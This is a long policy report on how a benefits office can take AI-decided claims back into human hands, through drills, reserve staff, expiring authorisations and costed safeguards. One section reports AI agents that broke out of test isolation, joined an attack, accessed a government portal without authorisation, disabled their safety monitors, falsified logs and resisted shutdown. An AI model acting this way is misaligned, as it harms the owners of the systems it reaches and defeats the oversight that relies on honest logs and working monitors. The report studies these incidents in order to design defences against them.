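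No government appears to have required drills of this kind for AI-run administration in 2025 or 2026. The closest requirements are for software testing. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28* requires Australian agencies to test their AI systems' safety measures by deliberately introducing faults. The agency's *Statement 26* suggests comparing an AI system with a reference such as manual processing. This is closer to a drill because the comparison requires people who can still do the work, but an office could make it once before launch, after which those people could leave. Britain's cross-government framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, covers system tests, model evaluation and governance activities such as risk assessments.

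In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries published joint guidance for critical infrastructure, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, it ends with a section on human oversight and failsafe mechanisms. The guidance covers AI that helps control physical equipment, so it would not apply to a benefits office. American agencies must already have a plan for discontinuing a badly performing system, and a government that wanted to require drills could add them to that plan.

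### Harm to claimants

Claimants in a regional week haven't volunteered for it, and some will wait longer or get a worse decision as a result. The office can limit the harm by leaving urgent claims with the AI system. Staff would first pick out those claims by hand, as they would have to in a real stop, and the AI system would then check for any they missed. At the end of the week, the AI system would take over any undecided claims, so nobody would wait more than a few extra days.

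The team's mistakes are harder to contain. If reservists push the error rate up by 5 percentage points, 575 claims would include about 29 extra mistakes. When the AI system's silent decision differs from the team's, the office could hold the letter until a senior official has looked at the claim. This would catch most of the extra mistakes if the AI system is accurate, but the office should do it out of the team's sight, or reservists may stop checking their own work.

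Leaving out urgent claims also makes the drill easier than a real stop. The team could make up for this by re-deciding closed urgent claims under a time limit, since nobody is waiting for the answers.

The drill still does some harm, so its benefits have to justify it. Suppose it finds a fault that, in a real stop, would have kept the reservists away for a week and left about 3,800 urgent claims undecided. If the chance of a stop is one in ten each year, fixing the fault prevents that delay for an average of 380 urgent claims a year, while the drill slows about 575 ordinary claims by a few days. That seems a reasonable trade as long as drills keep finding faults. An office that passes comfortably several times in a row could hold the regional week less often and keep the cheaper exercises.

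### Flattering results

Managers who know the date of a drill can cancel leave, print the manuals and pick their best people. Even without such preparation, a drill can be easier than a real emergency. Humphreys notes that power grid exercises often begin with everything working, including communications, though in a real emergency the phones may already be down.

The first drill should be announced, because its purpose is to find faults and teach people the procedure. For later drills, an outside auditor could pick the date at random within a three-month period. Reservists and their employers would know the period but not the day. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) advises companies to train for different scenarios, since attackers adapt. The benefits office could lose its phones in one drill and its connection to the tax register in the next.

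A week-long drill can't show how people would cope in the third month, when reservists are tired and their employers want them back. The office could have one team run the function by hand for a month every few years, or at least treat a pass as evidence about the first weeks only.

### Failed drills

An organisation can also fail a test and carry on, as Queensland's payroll board did when it relaxed its own conditions for launch. If a failed drill has no consequences, the benefits office can file the report, promise improvements and fail again the next year.

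One remedy is a rule that cuts the AI system's share of the work by as many percentage points as the drill fell short. Suppose the team manages only 20 per cent of the region's claims when the plan called for 30 per cent. The office would then have to take 10 per cent of all claims, or 100,000 a year, away from the AI system and give them to 50 additional caseworkers to decide by hand. With this standing unit, people could decide 30 per cent of claims if the AI system were stopped.

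The rule should allow the office to repeat a failed drill once within three months, since a drill can fail because of a flu outbreak. The office would also need perhaps six months to hire and train the caseworkers, and would have to run with a known gap during that time.

The rule also gives managers a strong reason to make the drill easy, because a failure would cost them 50 salaries. The auditor who draws the date should therefore also choose the claims, set the pass mark and score the result. A budget office could still cancel the drill, so the rule should treat a cancelled drill as a failed one.

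## Authorisations that expire unless renewed

Drills and reserve lists last only as long as someone insists on them. A sunset provision sets a date by which someone must act, because the authority lapses on that day unless the people who granted it renew it. Under an ordinary law, the benefits office could let its AI system decide claims until someone gathered enough votes to end the arrangement, whereas under a sunset provision the system has to stop if the legislature does nothing.

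### How a sunset provision would work

Suppose the legislature allows the AI system to decide claims for four years. That is long enough to measure rare, severe errors while people who remember the old process can still be called back. If the call-back list shrinks by a tenth each year, about 295 of the 450 former caseworkers would be on it when the term ends.

A year before expiry, the office reports the figures the legislature needs: the error rate on a random sample of claims, the number of severe errors and successful appeals, and the share of claims that people handled in the last drill. An outside reviewer then has six months to check the figures against the case files, which leaves the legislature six months to vote. The legislature can compare the figures with the stopping criteria that OMB advises agencies to set in advance.

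The drafters also have to state what happens if nobody votes. A proper default names the staff who take over and the claims they decide first. If the drafters write only that "the authority lapses", the office won't know who will decide the 2,740 claims that arrive the next morning, or whether the AI system may finish the 27,400 it has already started.

### Contracts, authorities and waivers

An AI-run function can depend on several permissions that end on different dates:

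| What expires | Who can renew it | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| The contract | The office and the supplier | The office loses this system but may buy another |
| The legal authority | The legislature | No AI system may decide claims, whoever supplies it |
| A waiver | The agency's chief AI officer, each year | The office must follow the waived safety practice or stop using the system |

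Only the end of the legal authority forces a handback. When a contract expires, the agency usually switches suppliers, and when a waiver expires, the only result might be a late round of testing.

The supplier's contract should let the office leave without penalty if the authority to use the system lapses. Otherwise, if the authority ended in year four and the contract in year six, the office would owe two years of fees for a system it was no longer allowed to use, and the supplier's lobbyists would cite the waste as a reason to renew.

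### The American record

Colorado passed the first modern sunset law in 1976, under which state agencies closed on a set date unless legislators renewed them. By 1982, 36 states had some version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*, which calls the results mixed. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982), by Common Cause, an advocacy group that had campaigned for these laws, found that only North Carolina had formally dropped automatic termination. By 2014, five states had repealed their laws and three had never had one, according to a study for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

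Texas has kept its sunset law since 1977. Its Sunset Advisory Commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, reviews each agency with the help of professional staff, holds hearings and recommends changes. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews, after which the state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (about 7 per cent of reviews) and abolished another 54 (about 9 per cent) while moving or merging their work. These percentages understate how often agencies were abolished when abolition was possible, because some reviews can't end that way. In the 2024–25 cycle, nine of the 12 bodies under review couldn't be abolished through the process, according to the commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025).

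Reviews in Texas lead to change far more often than to closure. The commission reports that legislators have enacted 80 per cent of its recommendations since 2001. For the benefits office, that figure is more encouraging than the number of closures, because a review that led to better records or a larger reserve would be worth having even if the AI system were always renewed.

But these reviews are mostly about whether the state should do a piece of work at all. Texas can abolish a board that licenses a trade and let the licensing end, whereas claims will still arrive if a legislature stops the benefits office's AI system. The Texas Juvenile Justice Department is a closer comparison, because somebody has to look after the young offenders it holds. Under existing law it was to close in September 2027, and a 2025 Texas bill proposed moving the date to 2031, with a limited review in between.

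### A surveillance power that lapsed and carried on

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an end date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and critics want to require a warrant before anyone searches the Americans' messages.

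In April 2026 a five-year renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act failed, and Congress extended it by ten days instead, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported. The House then passed a three-year renewal with criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules, but a motion to take it up failed in the Senate, 47 to 52, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* A last attempt at a temporary extension failed in the House, 198 to 218, and the authority lapsed on 12 June.

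Many Democrats withheld their votes for renewing a US surveillance program because President Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist with no known national security experience, as acting intelligence director, rather than because of the evidence on the program (WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*). A renewal deadline gives opponents a bargaining chip, which they may use in an unrelated dispute.

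The lapse also stopped very little collection. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that a court approves the scope of collection once a year, and that the law allows collection to continue until that approval runs out. The court last approved it in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the law expired. In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection. He still wanted a prompt renewal, in case internet companies began refusing to cooperate. An AI supplier might be similarly reluctant to run a system whose legal basis had expired.

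### End dates in AI laws

Laws that put an end date on a government's own use of AI seem to be rare. One of the clearest examples is a 2023 French law, passed for the Paris Olympics, that allowed a trial of software that scans security video at large events for problems such as abandoned bags and crowd surges. The trial ran until 31 March 2025, and an independent committee had to evaluate it. The committee found that performance varied widely across kinds of event. Parliament voted for an extension anyway, but the Constitutional Council struck it out in April 2025 because it was unrelated to the rest of the bill. Supporters then attached a new extension to the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

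Utah's 2024 law on disclosing the use of generative AI was due to expire in 2025, and legislators extended it to 2027. Because the law restricts AI, its expiry would remove a protection. Anyone drafting a sunset provision should therefore check that it ends the permission to use AI without ending the safeguards.

### Scrutiny or routine extension

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues for laws that expire. He traces one argument to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the constitutional two-year limit on army funding because it would make legislators debate the army again in front of their voters and give the opposition a regular occasion to raise the alarm. Gersen adds that a later legislature knows more than the first, which matters most for newly recognised risks. He also points to laws that did lapse, such as the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons and the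 independent counsel statute, neither of which required anyone to recruit staff when it ended.

In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) doubts that expiry dates lead to the debate they are meant to prompt. She argues that legislators often ignore new information when a law comes up for renewal, and that interest groups mobilise each time to protect what they have. Lobbyists and legislators both benefit from the repetition, since a law that is always about to expire keeps attracting campaign contributions. Her main evidence is American tax law, where a congressional committee's staff listed 251 expiring provisions in 2010. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a thesis more sympathetic to expiry, agrees that legislators rubber-stamped most of the early sunset laws.

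Her worry applies to the benefits office. The supplier has a large contract at stake and will send people to every hearing, while a million claimants each have a small stake and most don't know the authority is about to expire.

Kysar also observes that Congress can repeal an ordinary law once it learns better, as it did with the ban on HIV-positive travellers, which it wrote into law in 1993 and removed in 2008. But fifteen years is a long time to leave a faulty benefits system running, and her example seems to me to support Gersen at least as much as Kysar. Fagan and Faure (2011) reply in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars* that Kysar's argument is compelling for tax but that she applies it too broadly.

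The two sides are closer on AI than on most subjects. Kysar's presumption against expiry is weaker for experiments, and Gersen's support for expiry is strongest where a risk is new. In its first years, letting an AI system decide claims is both an experiment and a new risk. By the third renewal it may be neither, in which case the legislature could reasonably lengthen the term.

### Why a legislature would renew a bad system

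Whether a legislature renews depends less on the temporary law than on what would replace it, according to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, which models the votes. For the benefits office, the replacement is whatever its staff can do on the morning after expiry. The legislature will let the authority lapse only if

harm of a lapse < harm of continuing.

Suppose again that the AI system gets 8 per cent of claims wrong and staff get 5 per cent wrong, so renewing the system's authority for a year leads to 30,000 more wrong decisions than staff would make. If the authority lapses, the office needs 90 days to bring in a better system. For the 30 per cent of claimants whose claims are urgent, waiting does as much harm as a wrong decision. For everyone else, it does a tenth as much. These weights are invented, but some weighing of this kind is unavoidable.

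| | 50 caseworkers | 50 caseworkers and 238 reservists |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent claims left waiting | 49,300 | 0 |
| Other claims left waiting | 172,600 | 172,600 |
| Extra mistakes by reservists | 0 | 2,500 |
| Harm of a lapse, counted in wrong decisions | 67,000 | 20,000 |
| Harm of renewing for a year | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| What the legislature does | Renews | Refuses |

With only 50 caseworkers, the legislature would renew any system that got fewer than about 12 per cent of claims wrong, but with the reserve it could refuse any that got more than about 7 per cent wrong. The supplier can do this calculation too, so an office without fallback capacity can't use the expiry date to press for improvements. The result depends on the weights. If waiting did less urgent claimants a fifth as much harm as a wrong decision, the legislature would renew even with the reserve.

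Repeated short extensions can also do more harm than a lapse. Extending the authority by 90 days leads to about 7,400 wrong decisions, compared with 20,000 for a lapse, so the legislature is tempted to extend even when it has a reserve. If nothing changes in those 90 days, it faces the same choice again. After four extensions, it has accepted about 30,000 wrong decisions and still faces the lapse. An extension makes sense only if the office uses the time, for instance to test another system.

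### Making refusal possible

An authorisation could end with a phased reduction instead of a sudden lapse. If the legislature doesn't renew, the AI system might go on deciding 90 per cent of claims for six months while the office hires and trains people. Its share would then fall by 10 percentage points a month, as 50 new caseworkers started each month, until it reached zero. The system would decide about 750,000 more claims and make 22,500 more wrong decisions than staff would. That is well below the 67,000 for a sudden lapse, so the legislature could refuse to renew even without a reserve, if it was willing to pay for 450 caseworkers.

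The monthly cuts have to happen whether or not hiring is on schedule. If the office fell a month behind, about 8,300 claims would go undecided, which is unpleasant but probably not enough to make the legislature give in. Under Section 702, collection continues after the lapse but doesn't shrink, so Congress will face the same sudden end in March 2027. Like continued service under a contract, a phased reduction doesn't help if a court orders an immediate stop.

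**Staggered expiry** gives each region's authorisation a different end date. With ten equal regions and four-year terms, one region's authorisation would be due for renewal about every five months. A 90-day lapse in one region affects about 25,000 claims, which is as many as the 50 caseworkers can decide in that time if they do nothing else. The legislature could therefore refuse to renew one region's authorisation without creating a backlog, and the lapse would provide a new comparison between staff and the AI system.

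This works for only one region at a time. If the software makes the same mistakes everywhere, the legislature would want to stop it everywhere, but the caseworkers can cover only a tenth of the country. Ten expiry dates also give the supplier ten chances to lobby, and legislators may lose interest after the first few. They could leave the regional renewals to an independent regulator and vote only on the national authorisation.

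Renewal could be conditional on the office passing a drill. An office that has just decided 30 per cent of a region's claims by hand has shown that the country could live with a lapse in the authorisation. But an office that fails the drill does so because it lacks people, which is when a lapse would do the most harm, so the legislature would almost certainly waive the condition.

A milder penalty would be easier to enforce. The office could hold the drill two years before expiry and, if the drill failed, repeat it a year later. After a second failure, the legislature could renew the authorisation for one year instead of four, and the office would move claims back to staff as it would after any failed drill. The extra caseworkers would be deciding claims by the next vote.

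## When the AI's own conduct is the reason for taking the function back

Lawyers and engineers designed most of these safeguards for bankrupt suppliers, faulty software and changes of policy. They rarely considered an AI system that falsifies its records, uses access nobody gave it or bypasses a restriction. If the benefits office ever has to take claims back because of such conduct, it will depend on logs, copies and accounts that the system may have interfered with.

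### What has happened so far

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a hacking test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents probably attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

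A month earlier, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the government believes no personal information was involved and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

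Nobody appears to have reported a deployed administrative system that obstructed its own removal, though an agency might not notice such a case or keep it quiet if it did. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes the nearest reported case, in which two agents disabled or removed monitoring during internal coding jobs in October, for reasons OpenAI can't yet explain. In a laboratory test by researchers from Stuttgart and Oxford, agents told to switch off another AI system tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases, according to a Bulgarian press report, *ИИ иска право на самозащита*.

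The Medicare case is most useful as an example of delay. The agent got into the portal on 19 June, Canberra time, and OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. If the benefits office's system had misbehaved for the same 83 days before anyone told the office, the system would have decided about 227,000 claims, and the recovery-time test would not count any of those days.

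The office can shorten the delay through its contract. The supplier should have to report serious misconduct by the model to a named official by phone within a few days, even if it happened at another customer or in the supplier's own tests. Otherwise the supplier may be free to decide whether to report it. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion and said they would welcome a legal duty, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, but that these only call for officials to consider mandatory reporting.

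### What each safeguard takes for granted

| Safeguard | What it takes for granted | What the office should add |
|---|---|---|
| Case records | The log is true | A copy of the log outside the system's reach, checked against other organisations' records |
| Stop order | People control every account and key | An inventory of accounts, and a way to close them without any AI-run step |
| Escrow and rollback | The stored copy is sound | Several dated versions, with the test answers stored elsewhere |
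| Supplier switch | The next model lacks the fault | A test on claims that the old system got wrong |
| Reserve staff | Their tools still work and can be trusted | Tools that run on a different model, or on none |

### Records that may be false

A caseworker can decide a claim afresh even if the model's stated reasons were not the real ones, but not if the facts in the file are false. If Ms R.'s file said that she had missed a phone call nobody made, the caseworker might refuse her claim because of it.

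METR found falsified entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined from the July incident. All were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving an automated scorer rather than people. But METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler falsification. Some agents realised that they could edit certain logs, but also that those logs were not the authoritative record.

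The benefits office should therefore send its log every day to another body, such as the audit office, which stores it where the AI system can't change it. This stops later tampering, but it doesn't correct entries that were false from the start. The transcripts OpenAI gave to METR contained falsified entries too. So the office also needs records that other organisations made for their own purposes, such as the tax register's list of queries, the bank's list of payments and the phone company's list of calls. If Ms R.'s file records that her payslips match the tax register, the register should show a query about her around that time.

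A sample is enough to find out whether there is a problem. If one file in 200 contained a false entry that such a comparison would reveal, the office would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one by checking 600 files chosen at random. If it found falsified entries, caseworkers would have to go back to the original documents for every open claim, as they would with bare records.

### Accounts and the order to stop

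An order to stop the AI system takes effect only when somebody closes the accounts it works through. The benefits office's system would probably have accounts with the case database, the tax register, the payment software and the company that prints letters. It would also have keys, which are passwords that programs use to reach one another, and the supplier may hold some of them.

The office should keep an inventory of these accounts, naming for each one the person who can close it, a deputy, and whatever else would stop working if it were closed. The office should not rely only on its own list of the access it has granted, because the agents in the July incident obtained access that nobody had meant to give them. The tax authority can list the accounts that reach its register, and the bank can list those that can order a payment. Comparing these lists with the office's own would also turn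 up forgotten accounts.

Closing the accounts should not depend on an AI system either. Many organisations may soon have an AI agent that handles IT requests, and it could run on the same model as the system the office is trying to stop. The head of the office should be able to phone the people who run the payment software and have them close the accounts by hand. Someone also has to decide in advance what happens to payments the system has already scheduled, since cancelling them all would hurt claimants who did nothing wrong.

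A drill can test, with fairly little effort, whether the inventory of the AI's accounts is complete. The office closes every account on the inventory and, the next day, looks for decisions or payments that no member of staff made. Any it finds came through an account missing from the inventory.

### Old copies and new models

Going back to an earlier version of the model helps only if that version was saved before the fault appeared. Several researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models in the July incident had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, so a copy saved in June would probably have done the same. The office should therefore keep several versions from different dates and assume that the fault began no later than its first known sign.

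It should also store the confirmed answers to its test claims where no AI system can read them. An agent that finds the answers can pass the test without being able to decide claims, and the July incident suggests that some agents will work hard to learn how they are scored.

After a supplier switch, such as the Pentagon's move away from Claude, the new model may still make many of the same mistakes as the old one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. In a group of 71, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random. In a group of 349, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them,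 so an office that shortlists only the best models gets less variety than the number of suppliers suggests.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models' departures from human ratings were correlated here too. They then simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, almost everyone would have got at least one. Some of those without interviews were presumably poor candidates, so the 20 per cent isn't all error. But a claimant wrongly refused by one AI system seems more likely than chance to be refused by its replacement.

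Legal questions show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. When 15 models voted, the majority was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote did not reliably select it. Asking several models to vote on each claim may therefore add little.

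The office most needs to know how often a new system would repeat the old one's mistakes, which these studies don't measure directly. If a claim can only be granted or refused, two systems that both get it wrong always give the same wrong answer. Suppose that out of a million claims a year, the old system gets 80,000 wrong and its replacement 50,000. If their errors were unrelated, the replacement would repeat about 4,000 of the old mistakes. If it failed on half of the claims the old system got wrong, it would repeat 40,000. The replacement's error rate is 5 per cent in both cases, so the office should also test it on claims where appeals have already shown that the old system was wrong.

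People have to confirm the right answers for that test. Kim and colleagues found that a model that grades others overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct.

Similar mistakes on exam questions are only indirect evidence about conduct, since a model can misread a rule without falsifying a log. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) provides more direct evidence, reporting that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed outside systems. It may be hard to find a leading supplier with no such incident.

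METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether training caused this kind of misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reported that METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months. The benefits office can't safely switch the old system back on during that time, and it doesn't know whether another company's model has the same fault. It may therefore need its caseworkers more than it would after a bankruptcy.

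### Tools for the people who take over

METR had only days to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so its own investigation relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out. They also found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

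The benefits office has an easier job, because a caseworker can read a claim file in minutes. But its auditors may use AI to look for patterns across thousands of files. Their tools, like any AI tools the caseworkers keep during a stop, should run on a different model from the one that decides claims. Different models share errors, so auditors should also read some files themselves.

### Whether the risk is too speculative

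A procurement official could object that all this is too speculative to put in a contract. The known incidents happened in developers' tests and internal work, and none involved a system deciding claims. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, their usual safeguards against hacking were off, and many had an impossible task. A benefits system reads payslips under much narrower permissions than those agents had. Extra requirements also raise bids and may drive away smaller suppliers, while bad data and poor testing have already caused well-documented disasters.

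The objection is correct about the evidence, but most of these requirements also help with ordinary failures. Logs held outside the supplier remain available if it goes bankrupt. The office needs an inventory of accounts whenever it changes suppliers or suspects that a human hacker has got in. Tools that run on a different model keep working when a supplier withdraws its model, and a stop order given by phone still works when the office's network is down.

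Misconduct can also be more mundane than an attack on another company. In August 2026 Australia's signals-intelligence agency discussed an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, a change it could not undo (ASD, 2026). The agency cited the case as an example of goal misalignment, one of the risks in its guidance for organisations that adopt AI agents. A benefits system with a target of ten days per claim could do something similar by recording difficult claims as withdrawn. The office could detect this by comparing the log with the post room's records, which would show that people who had supposedly withdrawn were still sending documents.

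The objection is strongest against terms that help only if a system is deceptive and that nobody can check, such as a supplier's guarantee that its model has no hidden aims. The office could leave those out. Which of the other terms it needs depends on what the system can do. The office can probably do without daily copies of the log if the system only drafts letters for caseworkers to send, but if the system can order payments, there should be a complete inventory of accounts before it orders the first one.

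## What the safeguards cost and when they pay

The benefits office automated to save money, so anyone who wants it to pay for reserve caseworkers or a longer trial has to show that the expense is worthwhile.

### The reserve as insurance

If a caseworker costs the office $100,000 a year, letting 450 go saves $45 million a year before the cost of the AI system. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) estimates that AI across the public sector would cost about £4 billion a year to run, against gross savings of £41 billion. At the same ratio, the office's system would cost about $4.4 million a year.

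Each of the 238 reservists could receive a tenth of a salary, or $10,000 a year, half for two weeks of work on real claims and half for being available. The reserve would then cost $2.38 million a year, about 5 per cent of the $45 million.

If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the AI system has to stop for 90 days, the office would use the reserve once in 20 years on average. It would spend $47.6 million on the reserve over those 20 years, so each use has to avert at least that much harm for the reserve to be worth its cost.

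Without reservists, about 49,300 urgent claims would be waiting at the end of the stop. If the office then switched the system back on and cleared the queue at once, those claimants would have waited 45 days on average. With a benefit of $1,000 a month, the average claimant would receive $1,500 late. Counting the whole $1,500 as harm overstates the loss for someone who can borrow from a relative and greatly understates it for someone who loses a home.

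On that assumption the reserve averts $74 million of harm per stop. The office has to subtract $4.1 million in pay for the reservists who report, and $3.7 million for their roughly 2,500 extra mistakes if a wrong decision also does $1,500 of harm. That leaves about $66 million per stop, or $3.3 million in an average year, so the reserve pays for itself, though not by a wide margin. Changing one assumption at a time shows where it stops doing so:

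| Assumption | Value used | The reserve no longer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a forced stop | 5% | Below 3.6% |
| Reservists who report | 70% | Below about 50% |
| Share of claims that are urgent | 30% | Below about 24% |
| Harm to an urgent claimant who waits | $1,500 | Below about $1,100 |
| Length of the stop | 90 days | Below about 77 days |

The reserve still pays for itself if the chance of a stop is only 4 per cent, or if only 60 per cent of reservists report, but it loses a little money if both are true.

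The figure for urgent claims assumes that the office keeps all 238 names on the list. If fewer claims were urgent and the office shortened the list to match, costs and benefits would fall together and the reserve would still be worth having. But if a tenth or less of claims are urgent, the 50 remaining caseworkers can handle them without a reserve.

Long stops matter even if they are rare, because doubling the length of a stop doubles both the number of claimants who wait and the time each of them waits. Even a 1 per cent yearly chance of a 180-day stop would justify the reserve.

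Nobody has measured the 5 per cent chance of needing people to take over. American agencies had to give up Claude in February 2026, and the export order in June took two models away from every customer, but in both cases another AI model could take over. If a tested standby model could handle three out of four forced stops, the chance of needing people would fall to 1.25 per cent and the reserve would no longer be worth its cost. Testing a standby takes about 570 staff hours, or $38,000, so the office should do that first. It should then estimate how likely it is that a court, a legislature or a fault shared by several models will rule out every AI system at once.

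### Option value

That calculation treats the reserve as insurance against a stop that someone else orders. Keeping caseworkers also has what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open while more information arrives. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed the idea in 1974 for decisions that are hard to undo, such as building on wild land. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied it to business investment in a 1994 book.

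Suppose the AI system is deciding half of all claims. The office could let the 450 caseworkers go now, or wait six months for better evidence about severe errors. Keeping them for those six months costs $22.5 million in pay. But if a fault forces a 90-day stop after the caseworkers have left, the harm comes to about $100 million. Urgent claims account for $74 million of this, and the other claims for $26 million if a delay harms those claimants a tenth as much as it harms urgent ones.

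If the chance of such a fault is one in four, letting the caseworkers go now saves $22.5 million and causes $25 million of harm on average. Waiting is therefore slightly better, even though the system is three times as likely to be sound as faulty. A manager who asks only whether automation will pay off over ten years would answer yes and dismiss the staff at once. But the office could still dismiss them six months later, when it would know more about whether the system is faulty.

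The option loses value as evidence comes in. If the six months reveal no serious fault and the chance of one drops to 5 per cent, waiting another six months would again cost $22.5 million but would avoid an average of $5 million of harm.

A reserve that has already passed a drill preserves part of the option to reverse the delegation, and it costs less than keeping all the caseworkers. It costs $1.2 million for six months and reduces the harm of the stop from $100 million to about $34 million. With the reserve in place, keeping all the caseworkers as well would pay only if the chance of a fault were above two in three.

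Option value is small if new information is unlikely to change the decision. This may be the case when an AI system has already decided millions of claims under rules that rarely change, or when its mistakes do almost no harm, such as filing an email in the wrong folder. The option to return work to people is also worth less if several suppliers can do the job.

When US agencies removed Claude, about 100 Treasury engineers who had used it to write code moved easily to other tools, according to a spokesman (FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*). It was less clear whether two NASA chatbots had another model to fall back on. The Secret Service's chief information officer, Chris Kraft, said Claude models were "easy to change out" of its coding software, but stressed that an agency must keep testing alternatives (FedScoop's *Secret Service ditches Anthropic's Claude*). In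 these cases AI helped people with their own work, so the agencies still had staff who could do it.

### The price of the other safeguards

The reserve costs more than some safeguards and less than others. The fees for data export and escrow below are guesses, and the other costs are calculated from the staff numbers and running cost assumed above.

| Safeguard | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Daily data export, with checks | Half a post | $50,000 a year |
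| Yearly check of case files | 750 hours | $50,000 a year |
| Escrow with a yearly test rebuild | Assumed fee | $50,000 a year |
| Regional drill | 22 people for a week | $42,000 each |
| Test of a standby model | 570 hours | $38,000 each |
| Overlap when changing suppliers | Two AI systems for 90 days | $1.1 million per switch |
| Paid reserve | 238 people, ten training days each | $2.4 million a year |
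| Standing unit | 100 extra posts | $10 million a year |
| Six months of parallel running | 450 posts | $22.5 million once |

The first five safeguards would cost about $230,000 a year, or half of one per cent of the savings, if the office holds one drill and tests one standby. Even if these guesses are five times too low, an office this size could probably afford the safeguards, so the more serious objection concerns people rather than money.

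A standing unit would pay for itself only if the yearly chance of a 90-day stop were above about 14 per cent. It could still be the right choice for payments that can't wait the few days reservists need to start.

Canada's Phoenix pay system was expected to save 70 million Canadian dollars a year, so delaying it six months for parallel running would have cost about 35 million. By June 2017, outstanding pay errors came to more than 520 million. Some of these were overpayments, which the government could try to recover, and a longer trial might not have caught every fault. But the delay would have cost less than the value of the errors it prevented, even if it had prevented only a tenth of them.

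Many real offices couldn't fill in a table like this one. In 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, found that departments don't understand well enough what their services cost (PublicTechnology, *Great services drive had limited progress, NAO report finds*, 2025). In October 2026 the government told Parliament that its financial systems can't produce yearly figures for spending on digital transformation (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation*, 2026).

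### How large the savings are

The case against safeguards is stronger if automation saves a lot and each month of delay is expensive. *Governing in the Age of AI* (Iosad, 2024), a Tony Blair Institute report written with the AI company Faculty, gives the best-known British estimate of the savings, up to £40 billion a year. It starts from an official finding that current AI could automate about a third of public-sector tasks, which the report values at £58 billion a year. The gains, phased in from 2025 to 2029 and adjusted for inflation, total £199 billion over the five years, against costs of at most £9.2 billion.

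Two months later the institute's workforce paper gave a similar long-run figure but much smaller early savings. It left out 2.3 million teachers, doctors, nurses and others in short-staffed professions, because AI would reduce their unpaid overtime rather than the wage bill. Net savings would be £37 billion a year at full use, but would total about £15 billion after five years. The earlier report measured productivity gains rather than money saved, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable, but a finance ministry can spend only the money saved.

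404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research* also criticized the method, noting that the institute used ChatGPT to judge what AI could do after deciding that interviewing experts would be too hard.

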